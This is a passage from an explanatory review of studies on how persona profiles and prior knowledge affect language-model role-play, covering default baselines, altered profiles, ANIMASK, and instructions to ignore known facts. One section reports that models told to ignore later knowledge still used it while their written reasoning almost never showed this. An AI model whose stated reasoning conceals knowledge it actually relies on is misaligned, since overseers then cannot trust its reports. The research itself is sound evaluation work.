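One reason is luck. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPersonaBench*, test whether a trait buried in a long profile affects what a model does. In one task, the profile describes a vegan, and the model fills in a food survey that never mentions veganism. Each of the three questions offers two plant-based dishes and two with meat, and the model passes only if it picks a plant-based dish every time. Random choices would pass 12.5% of the time:

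½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125

Models don't choose at random, though. A model that tended to pick plant-based dishes, such as chickpea curry over beef lasagna, 80% of the time would pass about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51) without any indication that it was supposed to be vegan. The rate for guessing is therefore a poor substitute for S(0,0), which the tester has to measure separately for each model because their default choices differ.

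Huang and colleagues accept a task only after an automated audit and a human review have both checked for ways to pass it without the persona. The audit searches everything the model can see for leaked answers. A task may list a dish's ingredients, for instance, but not a label that gives away the verdict.

A familiar setting can also raise S(0,0). If a question mentions Quidditch, a model can infer that the scene is set at Hogwarts, even if the prompt contains nothing about its character. Questions about ordinary situations, such as a friend who is late for lunch, avoid this problem.

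### How recognition distorts the comparison

The 68 in the invented example is supposed to measure what the model can do with the profile alone. But if the model recognises Hermione from the profile, it has everything her name would have given it, and S(0,1) partly measures recall.

Suppose the 68 is an average over many characters, half of whom the model recognised. If the recognised characters scored 78, as they did with their names, the others must have averaged 58:

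½ × 78 + ½ × 58 = 68

If the two groups are otherwise alike, the profile's real effect without the name is 8 points, not 18, and the name's is 20, not 10. Failing to fully hide the characters' identities makes the profile look more useful than it is.

The tester can reduce this problem by asking the model to identify each character, as in the recognition check for name hiding, and calculating all four scores only for characters it can't identify. With invented characters, the name carries no information, so the comparison needs only two versions, one with the profile and one without. In HEART-Bench, for example, a personality profile raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by 47.1 points, and none of that gain came from recognising the character.

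### Changing the profile instead of removing it

Hermione's profile and the novels mostly agree, so an answer that fits both could have come from either. An altered-profile test makes them disagree by keeping the famous name in the prompt but changing a trait. The prompt might describe Hermione as careless about schoolwork and always late with her essays, then ask what she does on the evening before an exam. An answer in which she goes to bed with a novel follows the profile, while one in which she draws up a revision timetable follows Rowling's character.

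The test also needs a control, because a model might depart from the profile when playing any careless pupil, famous or not. The tester gives the same profile to an unknown character, Jane Mills, with new names for her friends and school. If 95% of Jane's answers followed the profile but only 75% of Hermione's did (again, invented numbers), the famous identity would have lowered the share of answers that followed the profile by 20 percentage points.

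Recognition no longer spoils the result for the famous version of the character, because the test is designed for a character the model recognizes. However, the test measures something narrower than the two-by-two comparison does. It shows whether the model follows the description or its prior knowledge when the two conflict, but not how much that knowledge contributes when they agree. A model could follow the changed sentence faithfully and still take everything else about Hermione from the novels.

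No published study appears to have run exactly this test. Jun and colleagues came closest, in a part of their experiment that was about morality and not fame. They kept each character's name, age, gender, origin and appearance, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the rest of the profile to reverse the character's moral nature. The new profiles had the same length, style and level of detail. These are the scores on PersonaGym, out of 5:

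| Model | Moral characters | Rewritten as immoral | Immoral characters | Rewritten as moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 4.80 | 3.98 | 4.47 | 4.73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.68 | 4.06 | 4.39 | 4.73 |

Making immoral characters good raised the models' scores. If the models had mainly been reproducing the original characters, both kinds of rewriting should have lowered their scores. The models were apparently better at playing good characters, whatever those characters had originally been like. The pattern was stronger in CoSER's multi-character scenes, where Qwen3-235B's score fell from 38.06 to 15.89 when moral characters were made immoral and rose from 29.66 to 33.13 when immoral characters were made moral.

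The table does contain a hint that the original identity matters. Moral characters rewritten as immoral scored 3.98 and 4.06, well below the 4.47 and 4.39 for characters who were originally immoral. The models may have had trouble playing a familiar hero as a villain. But the rewriting could also have produced cruder villains than novelists do, or left the characters with backgrounds that didn't fit their new morals.

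About half of the characters were invented. If fame held the models back, the famous heroes should have lost more from the rewriting than the invented ones. Jun and colleagues combine the two groups in these results, so we can't tell whether they did.

Their study also shows why a changed trait should be morally neutral. They compared two versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, saved before and after its developers trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model's fidelity to immoral characters was 2.4 points lower than its fidelity to moral ones before this training, and 9.7 points lower afterwards. If a model fails to play Hermione as cruel, the cause may be that training rather than its memory of the books. Making her untidy or unpunctual would be a cleaner test.

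*ArcANE* includes a cruder kind of altered profile. The researchers kept the character's name but supplied the development of a different character from the same novel, and still scored the answers against the named character. Qwen3-32B did no better with this profile than with the name alone. A second model, which the researchers had trained for this kind of role-play, scored 4.7 points lower than with the name alone, so the wrong description influenced it at least somewhat. But the score doesn't measure how often its answers matched the other character, as an altered-profile test would.

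Some characters already have conflicting published versions. *Beyond One World* (Ngokpol, Kerdthaisong and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 90 versions of 30 superheroes, with each version taken from a particular canon. Testers therefore don't have to invent a new trait, but the model may have read about all the versions. Success could show that it can recall the right one rather than that it can follow an unfamiliar description.

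An altered profile can confuse the judge too. A judge model that knows Hermione may mark down a careless version of her as out of character, even when it is given the new profile. Multiple-choice questions avoid this if each has one option that fits the profile and one that fits the published character. The construction of *AgentPersonaBench* would work well here. The benchmark pairs every trait with a contrasting one and presents a situation in which people with the two traits would make different choices.

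### ANIMASK: removing the persona at each decision

Zhang and colleagues have the most detailed measurements of what a persona changes. Their system, ANIMASK, stops a story partway through and has a language model play the characters from there. At every important decision, it also records what the model would have done without the persona.

The 40 sources are 20 English short stories published in magazines in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts. To make sure that the six models in the study didn't know them, the researchers ran five checks on each model. They asked it to identify the work from its first 300 words, fill in a character's name removed from a 50-word passage, continue a 60-word extract exactly, and predict the ending from the title and a synopsis of the setup. They also tested whether it knew the story by its title, author and magazine.

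The researchers reviewed every suspicious result by hand. They replaced one story because any model could guess its masked names. They kept scripts with predictable endings, reasoning that a model can guess a conventional ending without having read the script. This screening makes it very unlikely that a model is recalling a particular character.

They stopped each story between half and 70% of the way through, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write the personas from the text up to that point. A persona covers personality, speech, relationships, private knowledge, abilities and goals. One belongs to Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter in a town that has run short of water. She investigates persistently, and wants to find out why a certain woman's touch makes a cup pour endless water. (The researchers changed the names.)

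The same model then played all the main characters, while other models managed the setting and the minor characters. Six models and 40 stories gave 240 replays. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, picked out moments when a character made a choice with consequences.

At each of these moments, the researchers rebuilt the prompt without the character's relationships and motivations, and replaced the personality with the sentence "You are a character in this story." They kept the name, location, factual memories and story so far. Because these characters were not in the model's training data, keeping the name gave the model no prior knowledge. In the two-by-two comparison, the original and rebuilt prompts are close to S(0,1) and S(0,0).

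The judge sorted the actions by how hard the character pushes:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yield | Gives way or drops a plan |
| Hold | Waits, watches or avoids acting |
| Press | Pursues a goal by ordinary means |
| Oppose | Openly refuses, accuses or demands |
| Cross | Uses force, threats, theft or deception, or breaks a rule |

The judge first read the persona and the situation, without seeing the action, and chose the label that would fit the persona. It could add a neighbouring label if the persona clearly supported that too. It then labelled the actions taken with and without the persona, but wasn't told which was which.

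In one story, Lady Isolde Varne orders two visiting restorers, Caspar and Nell, to wait in separate rooms. Caspar's persona says that he stands by a companion in danger, so the judge expected him to oppose Lady Isolde. The persona changed what GPT-5.5 wrote. When given the persona, the model had Caspar refuse, but without it, the model had him walk towards his assigned room while looking for exits, an action the judge labelled "press".

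### Obeying a persona that wasn't needed

Zhang and colleagues report two figures for each model. Adherence is the share of decisions in which the model's action fits the persona. Efficacy is the share in which the action fits the persona and also has a different label from the model's default action, the one it takes without the persona. The last column covers only the decisions where the default action didn't fit the persona, and gives the share in which the action did fit once the model was given the persona.

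| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | Persona prevails over the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 17% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86% | 18% | 68% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 16% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 7% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 16% | 54% |

GPT-5.5 acted in character at 86% of decisions, but at 69% its action had the same label without the persona. Measuring only adherence would make all 86% look like the persona's effect.

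Adherence alone would also hide a large difference between models. Claude and Gemini have the same adherence, but Gemini's default action fitted the persona more often (81% of decisions, compared with 73%), so it had to depart from its default less often to match the persona. When its default didn't fit, Gemini followed the persona only about a third of the time. Claude is probably the better choice for a character who differs a lot from an ordinary assistant.

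Efficacy only approximates the share of decisions that the persona changed. By the time Caspar receives Isolde's order, the transcript already contains many things he did under his persona's influence. A model that reads about his earlier defiance may continue it even after the researchers remove the persona, and the decision then counts as unchanged. The scale is also coarse. A persona that made Caspar beg instead of bargain would change his behaviour a good deal, but both actions would count as "press".

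For the first reason, Zhang and colleagues treat efficacy as a lower limit and adherence as an upper limit:

efficacy ≤ share of decisions the persona changed ≤ adherence

For GPT-5.5, the true share is between 17% and 86%. The proof assumes that whenever the persona changes an action, the new action fits the persona. It also assumes that if the persona makes no difference, the model takes an action with the same label both times. The second assumption is doubtful because the model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt could produce actions with different labels. Running each decision twice with the persona would show how often this happens, and the tester could correct the efficacy figure for it.

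The judge's errors add more uncertainty. The three authors labelled a sample deliberately chosen to include many disagreements between persona and default. Their labels gave an efficacy of 18%, against 25% from the judge's labels on the same decisions. The labels are hard to assign, and the authors agreed only moderately (0.51 for actions taken with the persona, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A difference of one percentage point is too small to justify ranking GPT-5.5 above Qwen, but Gemini's 7% is much further from the rest.

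### A score of 79 without a persona

The researchers also interviewed the characters at five points in each replay, in copies of the conversation that didn't affect the story. Each character answered nine questions about their knowledge, relationships and traits. For GPT-5.5, they repeated this in a full set of replays in which the characters never had personas, and marked the answers against the personas that they had removed:

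| Average out of 100 | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 91.2 | 78.9 |
| Relationships | 94.9 | 79.1 |
| Traits | 96.4 | 79.3 |

A model given no description of Sela's personality still scored about 79. Recall can't explain this score, since GPT-5.5 had shown no sign of knowing any of the stories.

Part of the score must come from the model's default behaviour. A cooperative, sensible answer suits many characters, and it tends to score well because the judge starts from 100 and deducts points for contradicting the persona. In one of the questions for Caspar, Nell is in danger and he could escape alone. A model with no information about Caspar would very likely choose to help her too.

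The rest probably comes from the facts that remained in the prompt. Sela's memories include carrying free water to poor families, so the model can infer that she is generous without a personality profile. Zhang and colleagues didn't test removing the memories as well, so we can't tell how much of the 79 comes from the model's habits and how much from inference from the facts.

Some characters also scored far below the average. The median trait score without a persona was 90, but a fifth of the characters finished below 60, compared with one in a hundred with one. The average fell by thirteen points between the first interview and the last. So the persona helped some characters a great deal and others hardly at all, and it mattered more as the story went on.

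Even a test that uses only stories the model hasn't seen needs a run without the character profile, just as a test on Hermione does. Screening out familiar stories prevents recall, but the model's default politeness and caution still affect how it plays every role. If most of the characters in a test are decent and careful, a model can score well with its default behavior.

This default comes from an instruction-tuned model. With no persona, a base model would presumably continue in a way typical of such a story, but ANIMASK tested no base models.

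Characters could also give good interview answers without the persona affecting what they did. Isolde's persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and when Claude played her, she scored 100 for traits at every interview. But she backed down at a moment that called for force, as Claude also did without the persona. Across characters, trait scores were almost unrelated to efficacy, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.09 depending on the model. A questionnaire may therefore be the wrong way to measure a profile's effect on behaviour, even with a proper baseline.

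### Making the default fail half the time

Measuring the default takes extra runs, but a tester can also limit its influence when writing the questions by putting characters with opposite traits in the same situation. If one character would refuse Isolde's order and another would obey it, a model that always obeys gets one right and one wrong. On a two-option question asked about equal numbers of both kinds of character, a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%, whether that answer is bold or cautious.

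HEART-Bench works on a similar principle, because its wrong options are what the other characters would do. This probably helps explain why, without the characters' memories, no model did much better than guessing.

In a test with open-ended replies, the tester could give the model two opposite profiles in turn and ask a judge to match each reply to its profile. If the model wrote the same tactful reply both times, the judge could only guess. The tester would need characters at both ends of every trait, including plenty who are rude, reckless or lazy. Instruction-tuned models play such characters worst, so scores would probably be lower than on existing tests.

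## Can a model be told to ignore what it already knows?

Experiments suggest that telling a model to ignore everything it has learned about a character only partly works. Models are good at denying that they know something, but much worse at answering as if they didn't know it. If the instruction worked fully, testers could keep Hermione in the test, which would be much easier than renaming characters, inventing new ones or running the test in several versions.

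### Prompts that discourage recall

Jiang and Ferraro tried two instructions on the task of naming the speakers in a television scene. One told the model to retrieve the names from memory without reasoning. The other, the "gist" prompt, told it to analyse "relationships, key events, and personality traits" and not to retrieve who had said the lines. Each figure for an instruction is the average of two wordings:

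| Model | No instruction | Told to retrieve | Gist prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 77.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.2% | 57.4% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.4% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

The researchers describe the fall under the gist prompt as about 10%, which is seven or eight percentage points. DeepSeek scored 60.8% without an instruction in the renaming experiment and 56.4% here, so scores on this task can apparently vary by several points between sets of runs. The researchers take the similar scores in the first two columns as a sign that the models rely on memory by default, but the scores would also be similar if the instruction to retrieve had no effect.

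They then added gist prompts to the six tasks in which they had replaced the names. Scores fell further in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task, stayed the same in one and rose in two. The biggest fall was 6.1 points, and the biggest rise was 2.0 points, which is probably a single question. These results mostly contradict the paper's claim that performance "partially recovers" with these prompts. If the gist prompt had made the models reason better, it should have helped most on the renamed texts, where remembered names are useless.

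### Why a lower score doesn't prove that recall has stopped

The gist prompt tells the model to match the clues with "known characters", which requires prior knowledge of the cast. At most, it could make the model recall that Leonard is anxious rather than his exact line. Under both wordings, the model also had to give only the final answer, so it had to analyse the scene without writing anything down. A confusing instruction could lower the score by itself. The model might also recognise the line and avoid the remembered answer because the prompt seems to forbid it. Jiang and Ferraro accept that the prompt may not remove recall completely.

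A better check is to compare a model that has been told to ignore something with one that doesn't know it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and about 470 questions from forecasting tournaments. They told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended, and others happened after. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast both groups about equally well, but it removed only 48% of their advantage on the events they could have read about.

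The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared the two models on questions about the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2's training data covered most of that period, but GPT-5.1's didn't. DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. The two did about equally well on events that neither could have known about.

The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because elections get much more coverage. If coverage has the same effect in fiction, Hermione would be one of the hardest characters to ignore. Reading the models' written reasoning wouldn't reveal the problem, because about 98% of it contained no reference to later events, even when the forecasts were suspiciously good.

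Instructions to ignore knowledge work best when a question asks directly for the forbidden fact. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), three models ignored later facts about 82.5% of the time when asked for them directly, but only 19.2% of the time when the facts affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics will take place should answer 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came later. Personality questions are mostly indirect too, since they ask whether Hermione worries rather than asking for a scene in which she panics about an exam.

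Reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues, however, found that reasoning models forecast better but also benefited more from what they were supposed to ignore. The results may differ because a model can work out when the Olympics should have been held from the four-year cycle, whereas a forecast is more open to influence from a vague sense of what happened. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompting a model to recall relevant knowledge before it answers also helps, especially on indirect questions. None of these three studies tested fictional characters.

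### Denying knowledge but using it

Companies use language models to answer market surveys in place of consumers. A model simulating a consumer who has never heard of a product should rate it without using its own knowledge of the product. But no rating is objectively correct, so a tester can't tell from a single answer whether the model used that knowledge.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, solve this by pairing each real item with an invented twin. One pair is psyllium husk, a real food supplement, and "Psyllyer humb", which doesn't exist. The same persona rates both on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the differences:

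d = average of (rating of real item − rating of its twin)

If the persona's ignorance were convincing, d should be close to zero.

The researchers told personas that they had never heard of a real item, then asked whether they knew it. Across 24 items, two models answered 96 questions each and never claimed to know the item. In a separate experiment, five models rated 88 real items with good reputations, again after the prompt said that the persona had never heard of them. The real items scored 0.32 points higher than their twins on average (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference was positive for all five models and for 72 of the 88 items.

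This effect is fairly small. By comparison, when the models played experts who were free to use their knowledge, they rated items with good reputations at least 2.8 points above those with bad ones. But even the smaller effect shows that asking a persona whether it knows something is a poor way to check that it isn't using the knowledge.

For 90 items with bad reputations, the average difference was only 0.08 points because two opposite effects largely cancelled out. Real household chemicals and food additives scored 0.36 points below their twins on questions such as how safe a chemical is to use at home. Real companies and civic organisations scored 0.44 points above theirs on questions such as how likely the persona was to buy from the company. The lower scores apparently reflect what the models had learned about the hazards, while the higher scores may reflect only a bias towards the names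 of real things.

Lee and colleagues separate these influences by combining the difference for well-regarded items, d₊, with the difference for badly regarded ones, d₋:

familiarity = (d₊ + d₋) / 2

content = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

For household chemicals, d₊ was 0.285 and d₋ was −0.565, giving −0.140 for familiarity and 0.425 for content. For brands, the figures were 0.568 and −0.063. This calculation assumes that familiarity raises both groups' ratings equally and that good and bad facts have equally strong effects. The researchers also grouped the subjects by question type only after seeing the results, so the explanation is tentative.

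The method depends on the twins being fair substitutes. Of 1,158 candidates, the researchers discarded 697 because at least one of the tested models responded that it recognised them. A more serious problem is that "husk" is an English word, unlike "humb", so a shopper who had never heard of either product might sensibly prefer "husk". The researchers acknowledge that the names may account for some of the difference, but they didn't collect ratings from uninformed people for comparison. The 0.32 is therefore good evidence that the models treated real and invented items differently, but some of that difference may not come from stored knowledge.

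### Twins for fictional characters

The study covers products, companies and organisations, so it doesn't show how well a model can ignore a novel. To adapt it, a tester could give the model Hermione's profile and tell it to use nothing else it knows about her. Her twin would be Jane Mills, who shares her profile as in the altered-profile test. Here, though, the profile would agree with the novels, and the model would rate both girls on traits it leaves out. The leak would be:

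leak = average of s × (Hermione's rating − Jane's rating)

Here s is +1 for traits on which readers rate Hermione higher than most characters and −1 for traits on which they rate her lower. Without s, the high and low traits could cancel out, as the two effects did for the badly regarded items. The tester would also run the test without the instruction. If the leak were 1.2 points without the instruction and 0.5 with it (invented numbers), the instruction would have removed a little over half of the leak.

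Jane needs a name with associations similar to Hermione's, because "Hermione" might suggest an educated British family even to someone who had never heard of *Harry Potter*. Several twins would be better than one, and the model must not recognise them as Hermione. The tester could also ask people who don't know the character to rate both versions, though such people would be harder to find for Hermione than for a character from a less popular novel.

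### Characters who know too much

Prior knowledge can also make a portrayal worse, because a character often knows less than the model does. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee et al., 2024) tested this with 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Each question places the character at a particular moment in the story. For example, a model playing first-year Harry shouldn't mention Ginny Weasley when asked about his wife.

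Although the prompt already told the model not to mention anything from the character's future, GPT-4o handled only 46% of questions about future events correctly, compared with 90% of questions about past events at which the character had been present. Some of the questions don't test only recall, because they describe the future event themselves. For example, one asks first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school. A model that had never heard of *Harry Potter* might also answer as if that had happened.

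Ahn and colleagues first had GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, work out when the event in the question takes place. If the event was in the character's future, they added a specific warning to the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on future events rose from 46% to 94.5%. The model evidently had enough information about the order of events, but a general instruction didn't make it use that information.

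The GPT-4 judge tended to give higher personality scores to characters who revealed too much. When GPT-4 Turbo could look up passages from anywhere in the series, it answered only 33.5% of the future questions correctly but scored 6.55 out of 7 for personality. With the specific warnings, it answered 92.5% correctly and scored 6.27 for personality. When Harry says he has no idea what the interviewer means, the judge has less personality to assess.

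Catching these errors reliably is also hard. Ahn and colleagues' judges did much better when told what the character should know at that point. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) report in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* that even the latest models of the time struggled to spot mistakes about what a character knows, especially when the knowledge was familiar to the model.

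Prior knowledge can therefore both raise and lower a single fidelity score. Suppose it adds ten marks to a model's score on questions about Harry's past but takes ten off on questions about his future. Removing the knowledge would leave the total unchanged, and the tester might conclude that it had no effect.

### Does the model know where the character's knowledge ends?

A model may reveal too much because it doesn't realise what the character can't know, or because it realises and answers anyway. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases in three steps. The model first plays William Shakespeare and says whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate conversation, still as Shakespeare, it gets a multiple-choice question about who taught her to play chess, where the correct choice is "I cannot answer that question". Finally,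 it answers the same question as Beth. If the model denies knowing Beth when playing Shakespeare but still names her teacher, and names him again when playing Beth, it had the fact and failed to withhold it.

The test has 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. Some questions are about people from another time or story, and others are about modern things such as smartphones. The last column covers only the questions about people. It counts the cases in which the model denied knowing someone but gave the correct fact, and shows how many of those facts it repeated when playing that person:

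| Model | Recognised the limit | Declined to answer | Facts confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 47 of 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 510 of 519 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 388 of 388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 212 of 243 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 189 of 234 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 51 of 101 |

Most of the models could identify where the character's knowledge ended but often answered anyway. GPT-5.5 did this in 87.8% of cases involving people, but only 4.5% of those involving modern things.

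GPT-4o's failures are less clearly due to recall. In roughly 570 cases it denied knowing the person and then answered, but only 60 of those answers were correct, so most of the failures weren't leaks of a remembered fact. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to answer, because it included instructions both to select the correct answer and to respond as the character would, and for Shakespeare these call for different responses.

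When GPT-4o answered both questions in the same conversation, it declined 80.6% of the questions about people instead of 10.4%. Han and colleagues note that the model may only have been staying consistent with its earlier "No". A developer who just needs a chatbot to stay in character might not care why it declines. But a tester who asks about the limit first will overestimate how well the model behaves without a reminder.

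### Facts from training and facts in the prompt

When a model playing Shakespeare knows about Beth Harmon, that knowledge comes from its training. A character can also reveal something that is only in the prompt. For example, a game may give the model everything happening in a scene, including things its character can't hear or understand.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested this with 480 scenes. In one, a character who doesn't know Spanish hears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said, and the character mentions the mirror. Each scene has a twin with a different object and hiding place, which gives a baseline for lucky guesses:

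net use = share of replies with this scene's fact − share with the twin's fact

Across 11 open-weight models, net use of speech the character couldn't understand was 67 percentage points, and net use of speech it couldn't hear was 72. In one reply, the character claims not to understand a word and then adds, "Something about the parking lot, though." When asked separately, most of the models could correctly say what the character had understood or heard.

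Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely used the hidden speech. They still passed on what the character was allowed to know about 99% of the time, so they weren't just refusing to talk. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose net use of hidden speech was 26 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages. Higher reasoning effort reduced this to 3. For Gemma-4-31B, changing only the layout of the scene information raised net use from 0 to 62 points.

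Zhang suggests that the models behave like novelists, who often tell readers what a character failed to hear. When asked to write the character's line as the scene's author, the open-weight models leaked nearly as much as when they played the character. Net use was still 61 points in scenes with invented characters, so the models can leak information without already knowing the characters.

Zhang stopped this kind of leak simply by giving the models only what the character could observe, such as the fact that two people were speaking Spanish. Net use of the forbidden information fell to zero, and the characters still passed on permitted information as often as before.

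Removing text from the prompt does little to stop a model from using facts it learned in training. When Ahn and colleagues let GPT-4o look up only passages from before the character's current moment, its accuracy on future events rose only from 46% to 51%. The model could still recall Harry's marriage from training even though it wasn't in the prompt.

Sometimes a detail that appears too early could have come from either the prompt or the model's training. In one example from *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a model narrating *Toy Story* mentions Buzz Lightyear before any of the toys have met him. The list of story facts included a warning that nobody knew Buzz yet, which may have supplied his name. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, the model used Indiana Jones's famous line about snakes too early. The story plan mentioned his phobia, but the wording almost certainly came from training.

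Filtering the prompt works better when the model also has to justify its answers from what remains. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labelled facts from eight novels with the characters who could know them. Inspector Lestrade, for example, can't confirm a Sherlock Holmes deduction he wasn't there to hear. With no passages from the book, the model correctly declined 38.2% of questions about things its character couldn't know. With passages from anywhere in the book, it declined only 10.0%. When it was given only the character's own memories and permitted facts, and was required to say it didn't know if these gave no answer, it declined 81.2%.

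Kang and colleagues report that it is hard to make base models "unknow" things, as it is with instruction-tuned models, although base models reproduce many typical human mistakes, usually less often than people make them. They are exploring a system in which a second model estimates the probability that the simulated person would know a given fact. The system then accepts answers that use the fact with that probability. If a retired bus driver had a 30% chance of knowing who taught Beth Harmon to play chess, the system would let him name the teacher in about three runs out of ten.
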